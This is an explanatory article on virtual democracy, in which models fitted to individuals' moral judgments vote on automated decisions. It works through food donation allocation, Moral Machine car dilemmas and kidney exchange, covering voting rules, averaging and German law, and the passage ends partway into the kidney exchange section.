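# Learning individual moral preference models and aggregating them by voting for automated decisions

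## From individual choices to a group decision: the steps and the terms

Some automated systems settle moral questions by a predicted vote. Researchers ask a group of people to judge a few dozen sample dilemmas and fit a statistical model to each person's answers. When a new case comes up, the models predict how each person would vote, and the system combines the predicted votes into a decision. Researchers have tried this method or similar ones on self-driving cars, kidney exchanges, heart transplants and food charity. The method combines machine learning, which is used to build the models, with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision.

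Suppose a grocery store in Pittsburgh has a carload of bread it cannot sell, and someone must decide which of two food pantries should get it. Both could use the bread. The near pantry is 12 minutes away by car, in a neighborhood with a poverty rate of 18 percent, and last received a donation three weeks ago. The far pantry is 36 minutes away, in a neighborhood with a poverty rate of 36 percent, and last received a donation nine weeks ago.

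These two pantries are invented, but dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that matches surplus food with charities, made such choices by hand. Each dispatcher handled over 100 donations on a busy day. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a system the researchers built with the nonprofit to recommend a recipient for each donation.

### The steps

The first step is to choose the participants. Lee and colleagues recruited donors, recipient organizations, volunteer drivers and the nonprofit's staff. They left out the people who eat the food, partly because the nonprofit had no contact details for them, and relied on the staff of the recipient organizations to represent those people's interests.

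Someone also has to choose the features, which are the facts about each option that a model may use. An option described by its features is called an *alternative*. Lee and colleagues chose eight features after earlier interviews: travel time, number of clients, access to fresh food, median income, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation, donations over the past three months, and whether the food is of a common type. They left out the organization's type and address, which might have suggested its clients' race, gender or age and biased the answers.

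The participants then make *pairwise comparisons*, in which they say which of two alternatives should be chosen. In Pittsburgh, a web application generated the pairs at random, and each participant made 40 to 50 comparisons in a one-hour session.

Nobody can compare in advance every pair of pantries that might compete for a donation, so the next step is to generalize from the answers people do give. An *individual preference model* is a function fitted to one person's answers that predicts how that person would rank alternatives not yet seen. When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The system then applies a *voting rule*, a procedure that combines a set of rankings into a collective choice or ranking. The Pittsburgh system showed the top twelve organizations to a human dispatcher, who made the decision. A fully automatic system would give the donation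 to the top-ranked organization.

Each training question involves two pantries, but the real decision may involve hundreds, and this difference matters for the combining step.

### Where the idea came from

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) write in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that, as far as they know, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) were the first to connect social choice with ethical decisions by machines. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, the short position paper by Greene and colleagues, is about groups of humans and machines that have to make decisions together. Greene and colleagues worried that a procedure that only adds up preferences may produce an outcome that violates an ethical principle. They asked whether a system could treat its ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy agent" in the group,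 or whether principles need a different form, such as constraints. They wanted to replace plain preference aggregation with a "fusion" in which preferences could not override ethical principles. They did not propose having models of people vote.

They also pointed out that elections usually have many voters and few candidates, whereas the decisions that interest AI researchers often have few voters and many candidates built from combinations of features. The food donations fit this description well.

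The proposal to let models vote appeared a year later, in a parenthetical remark in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017). The paper discussed two approaches to building a machine that can make moral decisions, game theory and machine learning. In the machine learning approach, researchers describe each dilemma by its morally relevant features, collect human judgments, and train a classifier on them. For a car crash, the features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For a decision about who receives a kidney, they might include the chance of rejection and the urgency of the patient's need.

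People disagree about which features matter, and Conitzer and colleagues listed several ways to handle this. A system could adopt the values of one person or group, use only the values that everyone shares, or combine differing values, for instance by modeling the moral views of several people and having the models vote on the options. They named no voting rule, but they suggested in passing that individual moral mistakes might cancel out in the aggregate. They also acknowledged difficulties, such as deciding whether it is relevant that a potential kidney recipient has made a large donation to medical research. Another difficulty is that people answer the same dilemma differently when the wording or the order changes, which raises the question of whether a model should reproduce that inconsistency or correct it.

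Noothigattu and colleagues turned the suggestion into a working system for self-driving cars. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) named the general approach in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*. In *virtual democracy*, models predict each person's ranking of the current alternatives and a voting rule combines the predictions. The reason for using predictions is practical, since real voters would have to find time to cast an informed vote whenever a new dilemma arose. The framework is still taught. Procaccia (2026), who helped develop the car and food systems, presents it in a Harvard lecture, *Social Choice and AI*, as a cycle of data collection, learning and aggregation, with the food donations as the worked example.

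### Fitting a model to one person

Most of these systems assume a *linear utility*: a score for an alternative, computed as a weighted sum of its features. Write x for the list of features and β for one person's list of weights. The score is then

u(x) = β · x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d.

To apply this to the two pantries, we scale the three features from 0 to 1, so that 60 minutes of driving, a 60 percent poverty rate and 12 weeks without a donation each count as 1. The near pantry becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0.25) and the far one (0.6, 0.6, 0.75). If a staff member's weights are −2 for travel time, +2 for poverty and +1.4 for weeks without a donation, the near pantry scores −0.4 + 0.6 + 0.35 = 0.55 and the far one −1.2 + 1.2 + 1.05 = 1.05, so the model predicts that the staff member would send the bread to the far pantry. If a volunteer driver has the same weights except for −4 on travel time,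 the near pantry scores 0.15 and the far one −0.15, so the model predicts that the driver would choose the near pantry.

Lee and colleagues use "utility" in an unusual sense. They interpret a preference for x over y as the opinion that x provides more benefit, for instance to society, whoever receives it. In economics, utility normally measures what a person gets out of an outcome.

A linear score is a strong assumption. It implies that ten extra minutes of driving always offset the same amount of poverty relief, however long the drive already is, and it cannot represent someone who favors medium-sized organizations over both small and large ones, as several participants in Pittsburgh did. Lee and colleagues tried adding squared features to capture this preference. The curves then matched people's views better, but Lee and colleagues kept the linear form because overall accuracy dropped slightly,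 most likely because there was too little data to fit the extra weights.

The same staff member may also choose differently between two similar pantries on different days. A *random utility model* allows for this by adding random noise to each alternative's score and assuming that the person chooses the one with the higher total. The distribution of the noise, which usually takes one of two standard forms, determines how the gap between two scores translates into a probability of choosing each alternative.

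The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses normal noise, the familiar bell curve. Noothigattu and colleagues set its variance at 1/2 for every alternative, so that the difference between two noisy scores has variance 1. The probability of choosing x over z is then

Pr(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The staff member's scores differ by 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69. The model therefore predicts the far pantry in 69 percent of such choices. For the driver, whose difference is −0.3, the figure is 38 percent.

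The Plackett–Luce model uses noise from the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. With noise of unit scale, its formula for two alternatives, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

Pr(x over z) = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(z)).

The same gap of 0.5 now gives about 62 percent. The figure is lower mostly because this model assumes more noise. Multiplying all the weights by 1.6 makes the Bradley–Terry formula also give 69 percent, so the two models tend to make similar predictions after fitting. Plackett–Luce has a convenient formula for whole rankings. The person picks a first choice with probability proportional to e^u, removes it, and picks again from what remains. If a third pantry scores 0.05, the staff member ranks the far pantry first, the near one second and the new one last with probability 0.51 × 0.62, or about 0.32.

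To fit a model, the computer searches for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. Under Thurstone–Mosteller, it maximizes the sum of log Φ(β · (x − z)) over all the questions, where x is the alternative chosen and z the one rejected. This function is concave, so any local maximum the search finds is also the global maximum. The calculation requires little enough computation to repeat for a very large number of people.

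### Rules for combining rankings

With two alternatives and equally weighted votes, the obvious procedure is *majority rule*, under which an alternative wins if more than half of the voters prefer it. With three or more alternatives, there are several possible procedures, and they can produce different winners.

*Copeland's rule* compares every pair of alternatives by majority vote. An alternative's score is the number of others it beats, and the highest score wins. The *Borda count* scores alternatives by their positions in each voter's ranking. With m alternatives, each voter gives m − k points to the alternative in k-th place, so with three alternatives, first place gets two points, second place one and last place none. The alternative with the most points wins.

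These two rules come from an 18th-century dispute between two Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. Condorcet held that an alternative that beats every other one head to head should win. He considered the Borda count flawed because it can pass over such an alternative, as WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities* recounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* works through an election where this happens and finds good arguments for both Borda's candidate and Condorcet's.

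A theorem Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 explains why the dispute has no clean resolution. With three or more alternatives, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three modest conditions: it ranks x above y when everyone does, its ordering of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, and no one person's ranking always prevails. Every rule therefore has some defect, and whoever designs a system has to decide which one to accept.

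Copeland's rule can fail to pick a single winner when majority preferences form a cycle. If one voter ranks the alternatives x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so the rule returns a three-way tie.

### Five voters and three pantries

Suppose five people have to choose among pantries a, b and c. Three rank a first, b second and c third. The other two rank b first, c second and a third.

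Head to head, a beats both b and c by three votes to two, so majority rule and Copeland's rule both pick a. Under Borda, a receives two points from each of the first three voters and none from the other two, for a total of 6. Pantry b receives one point from each of the first three and two from each of the last two, for a total of 7, so Borda picks b.

Without pantry c, a gets three points and b gets two, so Borda picks a. Every voter ranks c below b, so c could never have won, yet its presence changed the winner. Borda therefore violates the second of Arrow's conditions. This matters for a food charity because the list of available recipients can change from one donation to the next.

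There is also a case for Borda's choice, pantry b. Two of the five people rank a last, and nobody ranks b last. There is a statistical argument for Borda too, if one believes that the dilemma has a correct answer which voters report imperfectly. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) present a theorem by Conitzer and Sandholm to this effect. If voters err independently, and each is twice as likely to rank the best alternative first as second, and twice as likely to rank it second as third, then the Borda winner is the alternative most likely to be the best. In the example, the votes are exactly twice as probable if b is the best pantry as they are if a is. The assumption that there is a correct answer may not suit moral disagreement, because two people who weigh driving time against poverty differently need not be making errors about a shared truth.

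A third way to combine people's views, without ballots, is to average everyone's utility for each alternative and choose the alternative with the highest average. When utilities are linear, this is equivalent to *parameter averaging*, or taking the mean of everyone's feature weights, because the average of the scores equals the score under the average weights. The result is a *summary model*, a single model that replaces the individual ones when a decision has to be made. It is much faster to run than a vote among thousands of models.

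In the example, the winner under averaging depends on numbers that the rankings do not contain. If the first three voters give a, b and c scores of 1, 0.2 and 0, and the last two give b 1, c 0.5 and a 0, then pantry a wins with an average of 0.6 to b's 0.52. Doubling the last two voters' scores leaves their rankings unchanged but raises b's average to 0.92, so b wins.

| Method | a | b | c | Winner |
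|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland (pairwise wins) | 2 | 1 | 0 | a |
| Borda (points) | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
| Average utility, original scores | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.20 | a |
| Average utility, last two voters' scores doubled | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.40 | b |

The pairwise comparisons can only partly settle whose scores deserve doubling. A random utility model captures more than a ranking because it includes how reliably a person prefers one alternative to another. But it measures the size of the weights only relative to the noise, so if one person feels twice as strongly as another and is also twice as erratic, their choice probabilities are identical. Setting the variance at 1/2 for everybody resolves this ambiguity by convention, treating all participants as equally noisy. People who answer consistently then get large weights and have more influence on the average, whether or not they care more.

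In the extreme case, some set of weights fits all of a participant's answers. Doubling those weights makes every answer more probable, so no finite weights maximize the likelihood. The size of the fitted weights then depends on when the software stops or how it penalizes large values.

Designers can impose a common scale. Lee and colleagues normalized each person's weights before averaging them into the group profiles they showed participants. This stops the most consistent respondents from dominating, but it also discards any real difference in how strongly people feel. Noothigattu and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in reading choice probabilities as values. If people choose a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, they write, the young patient's value to society is not necessarily nine times higher.

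Borda avoids the question of scale by giving every voter the same evenly spaced scores, in this case 2, 1 and 0, and adding them up. In that sense it is a kind of average utility in which the rule sets the scale.

### What is left for the combining step

The example was built to make the methods disagree, but they will agree on many real decisions. If all five people rank the pantries in the same order, Copeland, Borda and averaging all return that order. If only two pantries are available, Borda and Copeland both reduce to majority rule, though averaging utilities can still go against the majority.

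The earlier steps can also change the result, even if the voting rule stays the same. One more voter who ranks b, c, a would turn the three-to-two majority for a into a tie. In the opening case, removing weeks of waiting from the feature list while keeping the staff member's other two weights unchanged switches the predicted choice from the far pantry to the near one. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that such choices arise throughout the development of an AI system, from whether to build it to which data and objectives to use, and that a small number of decision-makers usually make them centrally.

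The designers' choices in the earlier steps can therefore largely determine the decision, even if the final vote is conducted carefully. To find out how much the combining step contributes, researchers can keep the participants, features and fitted models fixed, change only the method of combining the models, and see which decisions change.

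## Self-driving car dilemmas: 1.3 million voters averaged into one model

The Moral Machine website, created at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Whatever the car does, one of two groups will die. In one dilemma, the car can go straight and kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal, or it can swerve and kill its three passengers, a child and two adults. Visitors choose the outcome of 13 such dilemmas per session.

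The site's original purpose was to find out how people judge these cases. Noothigattu and colleagues used its data to build a system that a car could consult for a decision in an emergency. The data contained 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons by 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each. The researchers intended the system as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical means of avoiding harm and the law does not determine what it should do.

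Each outcome has 23 features. Twenty count the victims of each type, such as women, pregnant women, male athletes, female doctors and dogs. Two record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and, for pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally. The last is the total number of victims.

### From 1.3 million models to one

The system first fits a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each visitor's answers. It chooses the weights β that maximize the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log Φ(β · (x − z)) over those answers. Each answer adds a negative number to the sum, and this number is closer to zero the more probable the answer is under the model. An answer with a probability of 69 percent adds −0.37, and one with a probability of 31 percent adds −1.18.

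The result is 1.3 million lists of 23 weights. A food charity has time to let individual models vote on each delivery, but a car with failed brakes has a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore combined the models in advance into a summary model. Ideally, it would reproduce the votes. For any set of alternatives, the probability it gives to each ranking would equal the average of the probabilities that the individual models give. They knew of no straightforward way to find the weights that come closest to this, because the Thurstone–Mosteller model has no explicit formula for the probability of a whole ranking. They matched the scores instead, by taking the mean of the weights:

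β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

They proved that this choice minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the average of the voters' noisy scores and the summary model's score. Under voter i's model, the noisy score of an alternative x has a normal distribution with mean β_i · x and variance 1/2. The average of N independent scores of this kind is also normal, with mean β̄ · x and variance 1/(2N). The summary model must also be a Thurstone–Mosteller model, which fixes its variance at 1/2 and leaves only its mean to choose. The divergence is then a constant plus (β̄ · x − β · x)², and setting β equal to β̄ makes the square zero for every alternative.

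The proof is correct, but it concerns average scores, and averaging discards the spread of opinion. If a million people all give an alternative a score of 1, the average is 1, and it is still 1 if half give it 3 and half give it −1. The summary model has the same mean and variance in both cases, so it does not distinguish a population that agrees from one that is evenly split.

In an emergency, the car computes β̄ · x for each outcome still open to it and takes the highest.

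### Why the voting rule drops out

The last step is nominally a vote. The summary model contains noise, so it gives some probability to every possible ranking of the alternatives, and Noothigattu and colleagues treat these probabilities as shares of an electorate. If the model produces the ranking a, b, c with probability 0.32, then 32 percent of the imaginary voters hold that ranking. A designer could apply any voting rule to this electorate, but doing so directly would be slow because ten alternatives have 3,628,800 possible rankings. The designer would also have to choose a rule, and reasonable rules can disagree, as they did in the example of five voters choosing among three pantries.

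Noothigattu and colleagues proved that neither problem arises on a summary model. Their central concept is *swap-dominance*. An alternative a swap-dominates b if every ranking that places a ahead of b is held by at least as large a share of the electorate as the same ranking with a and b swapped.

Suppose, for example, that a summary model gives three outcomes a, b and c mean scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. With Plackett–Luce noise, which makes the shares easy to compute, the electorate looks like this:

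| Ranking with a above b | Share | Mirror image | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 32% | b, a, c | 22% |
| a, c, b | 19% | b, c, a | 8% |
| c, a, b | 12% | c, b, a | 7% |

The left-hand ranking has the larger share in every row, so a swap-dominates b. In the pantry example, neither a nor b swap-dominated the other. Three of the five voters ranked the pantries a, b, c and none ranked them b, a, c. That comparison favors a. But the other two voters ranked them b, c, a and none ranked them a, c, b, and that comparison favors b. Copeland's rule and the Borda count could therefore choose different pantries.

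Theorem 4.1 states that if the electorate comes from a single Thurstone–Mosteller or Plackett–Luce model, the alternative with the highest mean score is among the winners under every voting rule that treats all voters alike and is *monotonic* and *neutral*. A rule is monotonic if moving a winning alternative up in some voters' rankings never makes it lose and never turns a loser into a winner. A rule is neutral if it treats all alternatives alike, so that exchanging the names of two alternatives on every ballot exchanges them in the result. Borda, Copeland and plurality rule, which counts only first places, meet all three conditions.

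The first part of the proof shows that a higher mean score implies swap-dominance. Let a have mean score μ_a and b have a mean score μ_b that is no higher. Take two numbers, u₁ and u₂, with u₁ the larger. The noise could give u₁ to a and u₂ to b, or the other way round. With normal noise of variance 1/2, the first case is more probable than the second by a factor of

exp(2(u₁ − u₂)(μ_a − μ_b)).

Neither bracket is negative, so the factor is at least 1. Summing over all the scores that produce a given ranking shows that a ranking with a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b swapped. A similar calculation works for Plackett–Luce noise.

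The second part shows that if a swap-dominates b, no monotonic and neutral rule can select b and reject a. Suppose a rule did. For each ranking with a above b that has more voters than its mirror image, we move b up in the surplus voters' rankings until it is just below a. Because the rule is monotonic, b still wins and a still loses. We then move a down to where b started. A losing alternative cannot win by dropping, so a still loses. But each surplus voter now holds the mirror image of their original ranking, so the electorate is the original one with a and b exchanged. Because the rule is neutral and b won before the exchange, a must win now. This contradicts the previous step, so no such rule exists.

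The outcome with the highest mean score swap-dominates all the others, so it always wins or ties. Under Borda and Copeland, it is the only winner unless another outcome has the same mean score.

Noothigattu and colleagues derived a second benefit of the summary model, which they call stability. Removing losing alternatives never changes the winner under Borda or Copeland, whereas among the five voters, including a pantry that could never have won changed the Borda winner. Majority cycles cannot occur either, since every majority follows the order of the mean scores. Arrow's theorem still holds, but the summary model never generates the conflicting rankings that cause these problems.

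Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the result to more voting rules and kinds of noise. They used two weaker forms of dominance. In one, a beats b in a majority vote; in the other, at least as many voters place a as b in the top position, in the top two, and so on down the list. On arbitrary sets of rankings, many well-known rules can select an alternative while rejecting one that beats it by majority. When the rankings come from a suitable model, many rules avoid this, and those rules all select the same alternative. Fioravanti and colleagues think this should help a designer justify a decision by citing the good properties of all these rules.

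Those reasons seem weaker to the people whose answers went into the system. Monotonicity ensures that a voter who ranks an alternative higher does not harm it, which is useful when the rule counts that voter's ballot, but here the rule counts ballots generated from the averaged weights. Whichever rule the designer picks, it returns the outcome with the highest average score, which the averaging step has already determined.

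### Nine voters against one

Averaging can give a different result from a vote. Suppose ten people choose between outcomes X and Z. Nine of them would choose X 60 percent of the time, and the tenth would choose Z 99 percent of the time.

The Thurstone–Mosteller formula converts these probabilities into differences in score. Since Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, each of the nine voters scores X higher than Z by about 0.25. Since Φ(2.33) is about 0.99, the tenth voter scores Z higher by about 2.33. The nine differences in favor of X add up to about 2.28, slightly less than the tenth voter's difference in favor of Z. The average difference is about 0.005 in favor of Z, so the summary model picks Z.

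In a vote, X wins with about 54 percent, because the nine models give it 5.4 expected votes and the tenth adds 0.01. If each model instead votes for the outcome it gives the higher probability, X wins by nine to one.

The results differ because scores, unlike votes, have no upper limit. If the tenth person chose Z even more consistently, 99.9 percent of the time, Z's expected share of the vote would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the score difference would rise from 2.33 to 3.09, enough to outweigh twelve mild supporters of X. With other numbers, averaging can leave a sizable minority with no influence.

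The fitted scores reflect how consistently people choose, which need not match how much they care. By themselves, then, the scores don't justify choosing Z on the grounds that nine nearly indifferent people lose little while the tenth may care a great deal.

The example also depends on the voters' score differences being lopsided. If they were spread symmetrically around their average, the average and the majority would always favor the same outcome in a pair. Finding out how often they differ in practice would require data.

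### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the system on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. They gave each voter ten weights drawn from a bell curve around a common center, generated answers to random comparisons, and fitted models to the answers. They then held Borda votes over sets of five alternatives, once with the true models of 20 voters and once with the fitted ones, and counted how often the winners matched. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. With 30 comparisons per voter the winners matched in 84.3 percent of cases, and with 100 comparisons in 92.4 percent. They repeated the test with one setting changed at a time:

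| Simulated setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These figures measure only the learning step, because the system held the same kind of vote both times. The last row comes closest to the 23 features of the Moral Machine, and even there each simulated voter answered at least twice as many questions as the average visitor to the website. But doubling the number of voters improved the match, and the Moral Machine had over a million voters, so its collective choices may be more accurate than its models of individuals.

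In a second simulation, Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step by giving the system the true weights and comparing the winner under the average weights with the winner of a Borda vote among the individual models. Agreement increased with the number of voters and reached 93.9 percent. The test was fairly easy, though, because the simulated voters came from a single bell curve. The curve is symmetric, so with enough voters the average and the majority agree on every pair, and disagreements appear only because a Borda score also depends on the other alternatives. A population with a few very consistent dissenters, like the one in the nine-against-one example, would be a harder test.

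The Moral Machine data provided a more realistic population. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would vote on a new dilemma, so they could check the averaging but not the learning step. They repeatedly chose a voter at random, drew a ranking from that voter's fitted model, and applied Borda to the collected rankings. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the winner matched the summary model's choice 98.2 percent of the time with two alternatives, falling gradually to 95.1 percent with ten.

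The Borda vote and the average used the same participants, features and fitted models, so this experiment isolates the effect of how the models are combined. Replacing the vote with the average changed only about one decision in 55 when there were two alternatives and one in 20 when there were ten. With two alternatives, Borda is equivalent to majority rule, so the changed decisions are ones where the average went against the predicted majority, except for any near-ties in which random sampling tipped the vote.

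Noothigattu and colleagues call the 98.2 percent "accuracy," but it measures how often two ways of using the same models agree. If the models misrepresent the people, the vote and the average will both be wrong and can still match. An overall percentage also doesn't show which decisions changed. Changes scattered at random would matter less than changes that all concerned, say, passengers against pedestrians.

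To reduce the loss, Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing the single average with a few models, each for part of the population. This mixture could represent a population that has split in two, but Theorem 4.1 would no longer apply, and the designer would again have to choose a voting rule.

### Fourteen answers and 23 weights

The untested learning step is probably the weaker one. Each answer shows only that β · (x − z) is probably positive, where x is the outcome the person chose and z is the other outcome. Fourteen answers cannot determine 23 unknown weights.

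The 14 answers hardly restrict the weights. If the questions are linearly independent, meaning that no question's list of feature differences is a linear combination of the others', then the 14 equations β · (x − z) = 1, one for each question, have a solution whatever the person answered. A model could therefore fit even answers chosen by coin toss. The weights can also shift in at least nine independent directions without affecting any of the 14 answers, though these shifts affect predictions about new dilemmas.

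A perfect fit also means the likelihood has no finite maximum, and perfect fits are normal with 14 answers and 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues describe plain maximum likelihood, without a penalty on large weights, so the size of a visitor's weights depends on where the software stops searching. The stopping point can therefore change how much a visitor influences the average, since larger weights allowed one voter to outweigh nine.

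One of the 23 weights is redundant, because the total number of victims is the sum of the 20 counts. Adding 1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 1 from the weight on each count leaves every score unchanged. This doesn't affect decisions, but it means no amount of data could determine all the weights separately.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models, and they expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out in the later steps. This is a good argument for independent random errors, because averaging over 1.3 million people reduces them by a factor of about 1,140, the square root of the number of people, but averaging does not reduce an error that the models share.

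### Borrowing strength from other voters

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a better way to use short sets of answers from the same website. They first broke the types of character down into 18 abstract features, rather than giving each type its own weight. A female doctor, for example, counts as female and as a doctor, so a person's answer about her also provides information about how that person weighs male doctors.

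Their second change was to link the individual models. They assumed that the weights of person i come from a normal distribution that describes the person's group, such as a country:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g).

Here w_g is the group's average list of weights, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm, and Σ_g describes how much people differ on each feature and how differences on one feature relate to differences on another. For instance, people who value infants highly probably value pregnancy highly too, so an answer about one helps predict answers about the other. The computer estimates the group norm, the differences and everyone's individual weights together. The model is *hierarchical* because it has a level for individuals and a level for the group.

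A simplified example with one weight shows what the link does. Suppose the group's average weight on some feature is 1, and individual weights vary around it with a variance of 1. One person's answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of −1, but there are so few of them that this estimate has a variance of 3. The model combines the two figures in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

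(1 × 1 + ⅓ × (−1)) / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5.

The model assigns the person a positive weight, even though their own answers pointed to a negative one. With ten times as many answers, the variance would fall to 0.3 and the estimate would move to about −0.54. The more questions a person answers, the more their model reflects their own answers rather than the group's. The link to the group also keeps the weights finite, because very large weights would be improbable given the rest of the group.

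To test the method, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers of 10,000 randomly chosen respondents. They fitted models to the first eight answers and predicted the other five, for groups of 4 to 128 people. They compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones. Two used a single set of weights for everybody, one with weights on the characters and the other on the abstract features. The third gave each person separate weights with no link to the group.

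The hierarchical model's predictions improved as the groups grew. Those of the third of the simpler models did not, because under that model one person's answers carry no information about anyone else. Unlike the 98.2 percent figure, this test compares predictions with people's actual choices.

Kim and colleagues also analyzed response times for 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States. People tended to answer more slowly when the model put the probability of their choice closer to 50 percent. This is some evidence that the fitted probabilities reflect how hard a dilemma is for the person facing it. A voter with a predicted 60 percent preference for X may therefore well find the choice difficult, but the probability still doesn't measure how much that voter would mind losing the vote.

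Kim and colleagues did not combine their models into decisions, but they regarded the method of Noothigattu and colleagues as a natural complement to theirs. Noothigattu and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model as a remedy for having too few answers. Using the two methods together would probably make a vote and an average agree more often, partly because the hierarchical model makes the models of unusual people more like everyone else's before any votes are counted.

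### Cars on the road and German law

No carmaker or regulator is publicly known to use such a system. Some people in the industry reject the premise that a self-driving car will have to choose who dies. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an August 2026 article in the French car magazine Caradisiac, reported that David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, considers this a myth, because in theory a self-driving car should never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. The magazine sounded doubtful, and a theoretical guarantee does not cover every mechanical failure or everything other drivers do. But cars mostly deal with risks, such as how close to pass a cyclist when a truck is approaching, and the Moral Machine asked only about deaths that were certain. Noothigattu and colleagues list the lack of probabilities and degrees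 of harm among the weaknesses of the data.

German law would prevent a car from using most of the 23 features as the voters did. A 2021 law amended the Road Traffic Act to require autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If harm is unavoidable and different legally protected interests are at stake, the system must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, it may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. A vehicle that does not meet these requirements cannot get an operating permit. The clause on personal characteristics was unchanged in May 2026 in the text published by the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz).

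The clause follows a 2017 recommendation by a government ethics commission, which ruled out distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments, such as counting people, according to *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide from the international law firm CMS.

Eighteen of the Moral Machine's 20 character types are human. The German rule would require giving them all the same weight, whatever the voters thought of doctors, athletes or the elderly. The other two are a dog and a cat, which cannot count against a person because human life takes priority. A linear score cannot guarantee that priority unless the animals' weight is zero, because enough dogs would otherwise outweigh one human. The model could still use the number of people, whether they are inside or outside the car, and perhaps whether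 they were crossing legally, since that is an action and may not count as a personal characteristic. A 2022 decree also limits the use of position, since it forbids a car to put its occupants' lives ahead of other people's.

A model with three weights would be far easier to learn from 14 answers than one with 23. It would also leave the voters much less to decide, since the law would already have settled most of the questions the website asked them.

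## Kidney exchange: breaking ties with weights from a public survey

German law would leave voters little to decide about how a self-driving car handles emergencies. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) gave the public a similarly narrow role in deciding which patients should receive kidneys from living donors. Their system uses moral judgments from a survey only to break ties between plans that would help the same number of patients.

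### How an exchange finds transplants

Over 90,000 people were on the US kidney waiting list in 2025, and most patients wait three to five years for a kidney from a deceased donor (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026, *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*). Many patients have a friend or relative who would donate a kidney but is medically incompatible, often because of blood type. A kidney exchange lets such patient-donor pairs trade donors. In the simplest trade, between two pairs, each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient.

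Longer *cycles* work the same way, with each donor giving to the next pair's patient and the last donor giving to the first pair's patient. Surgeons have to perform all the operations in a cycle at once, because a donor whose own patient already has a kidney might otherwise back out. Every additional pair needs another operating room and surgical team, so exchanges usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. A *chain* starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. The recipient's donor then gives to the next pair's patient, and so on. Every pair in a chain receives a kidney before it gives one, so the operations can take place at different times and chains can be longer than cycles.

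No donor can give two kidneys, so the cycles and chains in a plan cannot share a pair. Exchanges find the best plan with an *integer program*, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each possible cycle or chain c has a variable x_c, which is 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if not, and a weight w_c, which is the sum of the weights of its transplants. The computer then solves

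maximize Σ w_c x_c, subject to Σ x_c ≤ 1 over the cycles and chains that contain v, for every pair v.

If every transplant has a weight of 1, the solution maximizes the number of transplants. Most real exchanges use other weights. In the US exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing, a committee sets them, considering factors such as which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ. Freedman and colleagues say the weights in real exchanges are often opaque and ad hoc.

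Equal weights often leave a tie. Suppose an exchange has three pairs. In pair 2, the patient has blood type A and the donor has type B. In pairs 1 and 3, the patient has type B and the donor has type A. Pair 2 can trade with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both, so only two of the three patients receive a kidney. Equal weights give no basis for choosing between patients 1 and 3, so the choice depends on details of the software, which Chang and colleagues call the "whims of solvers."

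### Two surveys and eight patients

Freedman and colleagues ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 100 people read a short description of the kidney waiting list, then listed four facts about patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants therefore helped choose the features, whereas in the car and food donation studies the researchers chose them.

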